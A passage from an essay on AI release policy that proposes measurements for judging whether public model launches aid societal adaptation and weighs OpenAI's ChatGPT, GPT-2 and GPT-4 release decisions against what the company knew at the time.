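| Share of failures predicted | Serious failures on a list written before release, divided by all serious failures found in the following year | No rise over several releases |
| Rivals' testing times | Days of safety testing before each rival's launch | A clear fall after the release |
| Institutional readiness | Share of a fixed sample of schools, hospitals and public agencies that pass a practical exercise each year | No faster rise than before the release |

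The list of predicted failures would have to be short, or a developer could score well by listing everything. If a developer listed 20 failures and users then met ten serious ones, four of them on the list, the developer would score 40%. A rising score would support premise 3, because the developer would be learning what to expect. A score near 100% would weaken premise 1, because a developer that can predict nearly all failures can test for them before release. The learning claim would then be less important because the policy had worked.

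Testing time is a crude measure of care, because a company can test slowly and badly, or use automation to test faster without missing more. It would still help show whether a launch made rivals hurry. An ordinary improvement in readiness scores would also not be enough to meet the break-even condition, which requires adaptation to speed up at least as much as AI progress does.

The first three measurements are now practical at OpenAI. ITPro reports that the company has signed agreements with four independent organisations (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire), which may see training and evaluation data, source code and monitoring systems, depending on the work. These organisations could keep the list of predictions and count the failures themselves. Measuring rivals' testing times would require other developers to report to a common body, which OpenAI can't arrange alone.

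OpenAI has already accepted part of this approach for training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a "safety case", a structured argument from evidence that a system's risks are acceptable, as used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI says it is still working towards full safety cases. A similar document for a public release could include the measurements above and state which results would lead the company to restrict or withdraw the model.

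### Judging the 2022 decision by what was known

OpenAI had little of this evidence in November 2022, and its defenders can fairly say that critics should judge the launch by what the company knew then rather than by how it turned out. API customers had been using similar models for months, Meta's public chatbot had not started a race, and people at OpenAI expected modest interest. Given that, it is hard to blame the company for not foreseeing Google's "code red".

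It is easier to blame OpenAI for not preparing in case its forecast was wrong. The highest guess in its reported betting pool was 100,000 users in the first week, so OpenAI would not have expected a temporary limit of 200,000 to turn anyone away. If the forecast failed, the limit would have given OpenAI time to decide what to do. It might not have prevented a race, since rivals would also have learned from a long waiting list that the public wanted chatbots. But OpenAI had warned of a race in its 2018 charter, so it already knew of the danger, even if the cause was new.

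The same standard applies to OpenAI's earlier caution about GPT-2. The Decoder reported Miles Brundage's view that many safety experts had appreciated the model's gradual release. Altman later called the concern behind it misplaced, but he was judging in retrospect. Anyone who excuses the ChatGPT launch because nobody could foresee its effects should excuse the people who held back GPT-2 for the same reason.

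What OpenAI knew in 2022 matters for judging whether it acted responsibly then, but not for whether the six premises are true. Anyone deciding on a new release should use all the evidence available by that time, so ignorance becomes a weaker excuse with each launch. By March 2023, OpenAI had seen its rivals react to ChatGPT and had forecasts that a further delay would reduce acceleration, so it understood the risk much better when it released GPT-4.
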